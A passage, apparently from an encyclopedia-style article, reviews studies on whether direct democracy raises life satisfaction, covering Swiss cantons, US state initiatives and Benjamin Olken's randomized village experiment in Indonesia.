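Later tests have weakened the result. In 2008 David Dorn and colleagues found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction after accounting for differences between language regions. French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have weaker voting rights, and their residents report lower satisfaction, possibly for unrelated cultural reasons. Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen and Adrian Vatter found in 2012 that frequent votes were associated with greater satisfaction with democracy but not with greater happiness. By contrast,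 Benjamin Radcliff and Gregory Shufeldt found in 2016 that Americans were more satisfied with their lives in states that had made more use of citizens' initiatives.

An experiment in Indonesia avoids comparing places with different cultures. The economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 villages to choose public projects, such as roads or wells, either at a meeting of local representatives or by a direct vote of all adults. Villagers who voted were much more satisfied with the project and more willing to contribute to it, even though the two methods mostly led to similar projects.

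Olken's result supports the idea that people value having a say for its own sake, at least when their vote decides something. It also shows why critics worry about empty consultations. If taking part makes people happier with much the same decision, a company has a reason to ask the public's opinion even when it does not intend to change its plans.
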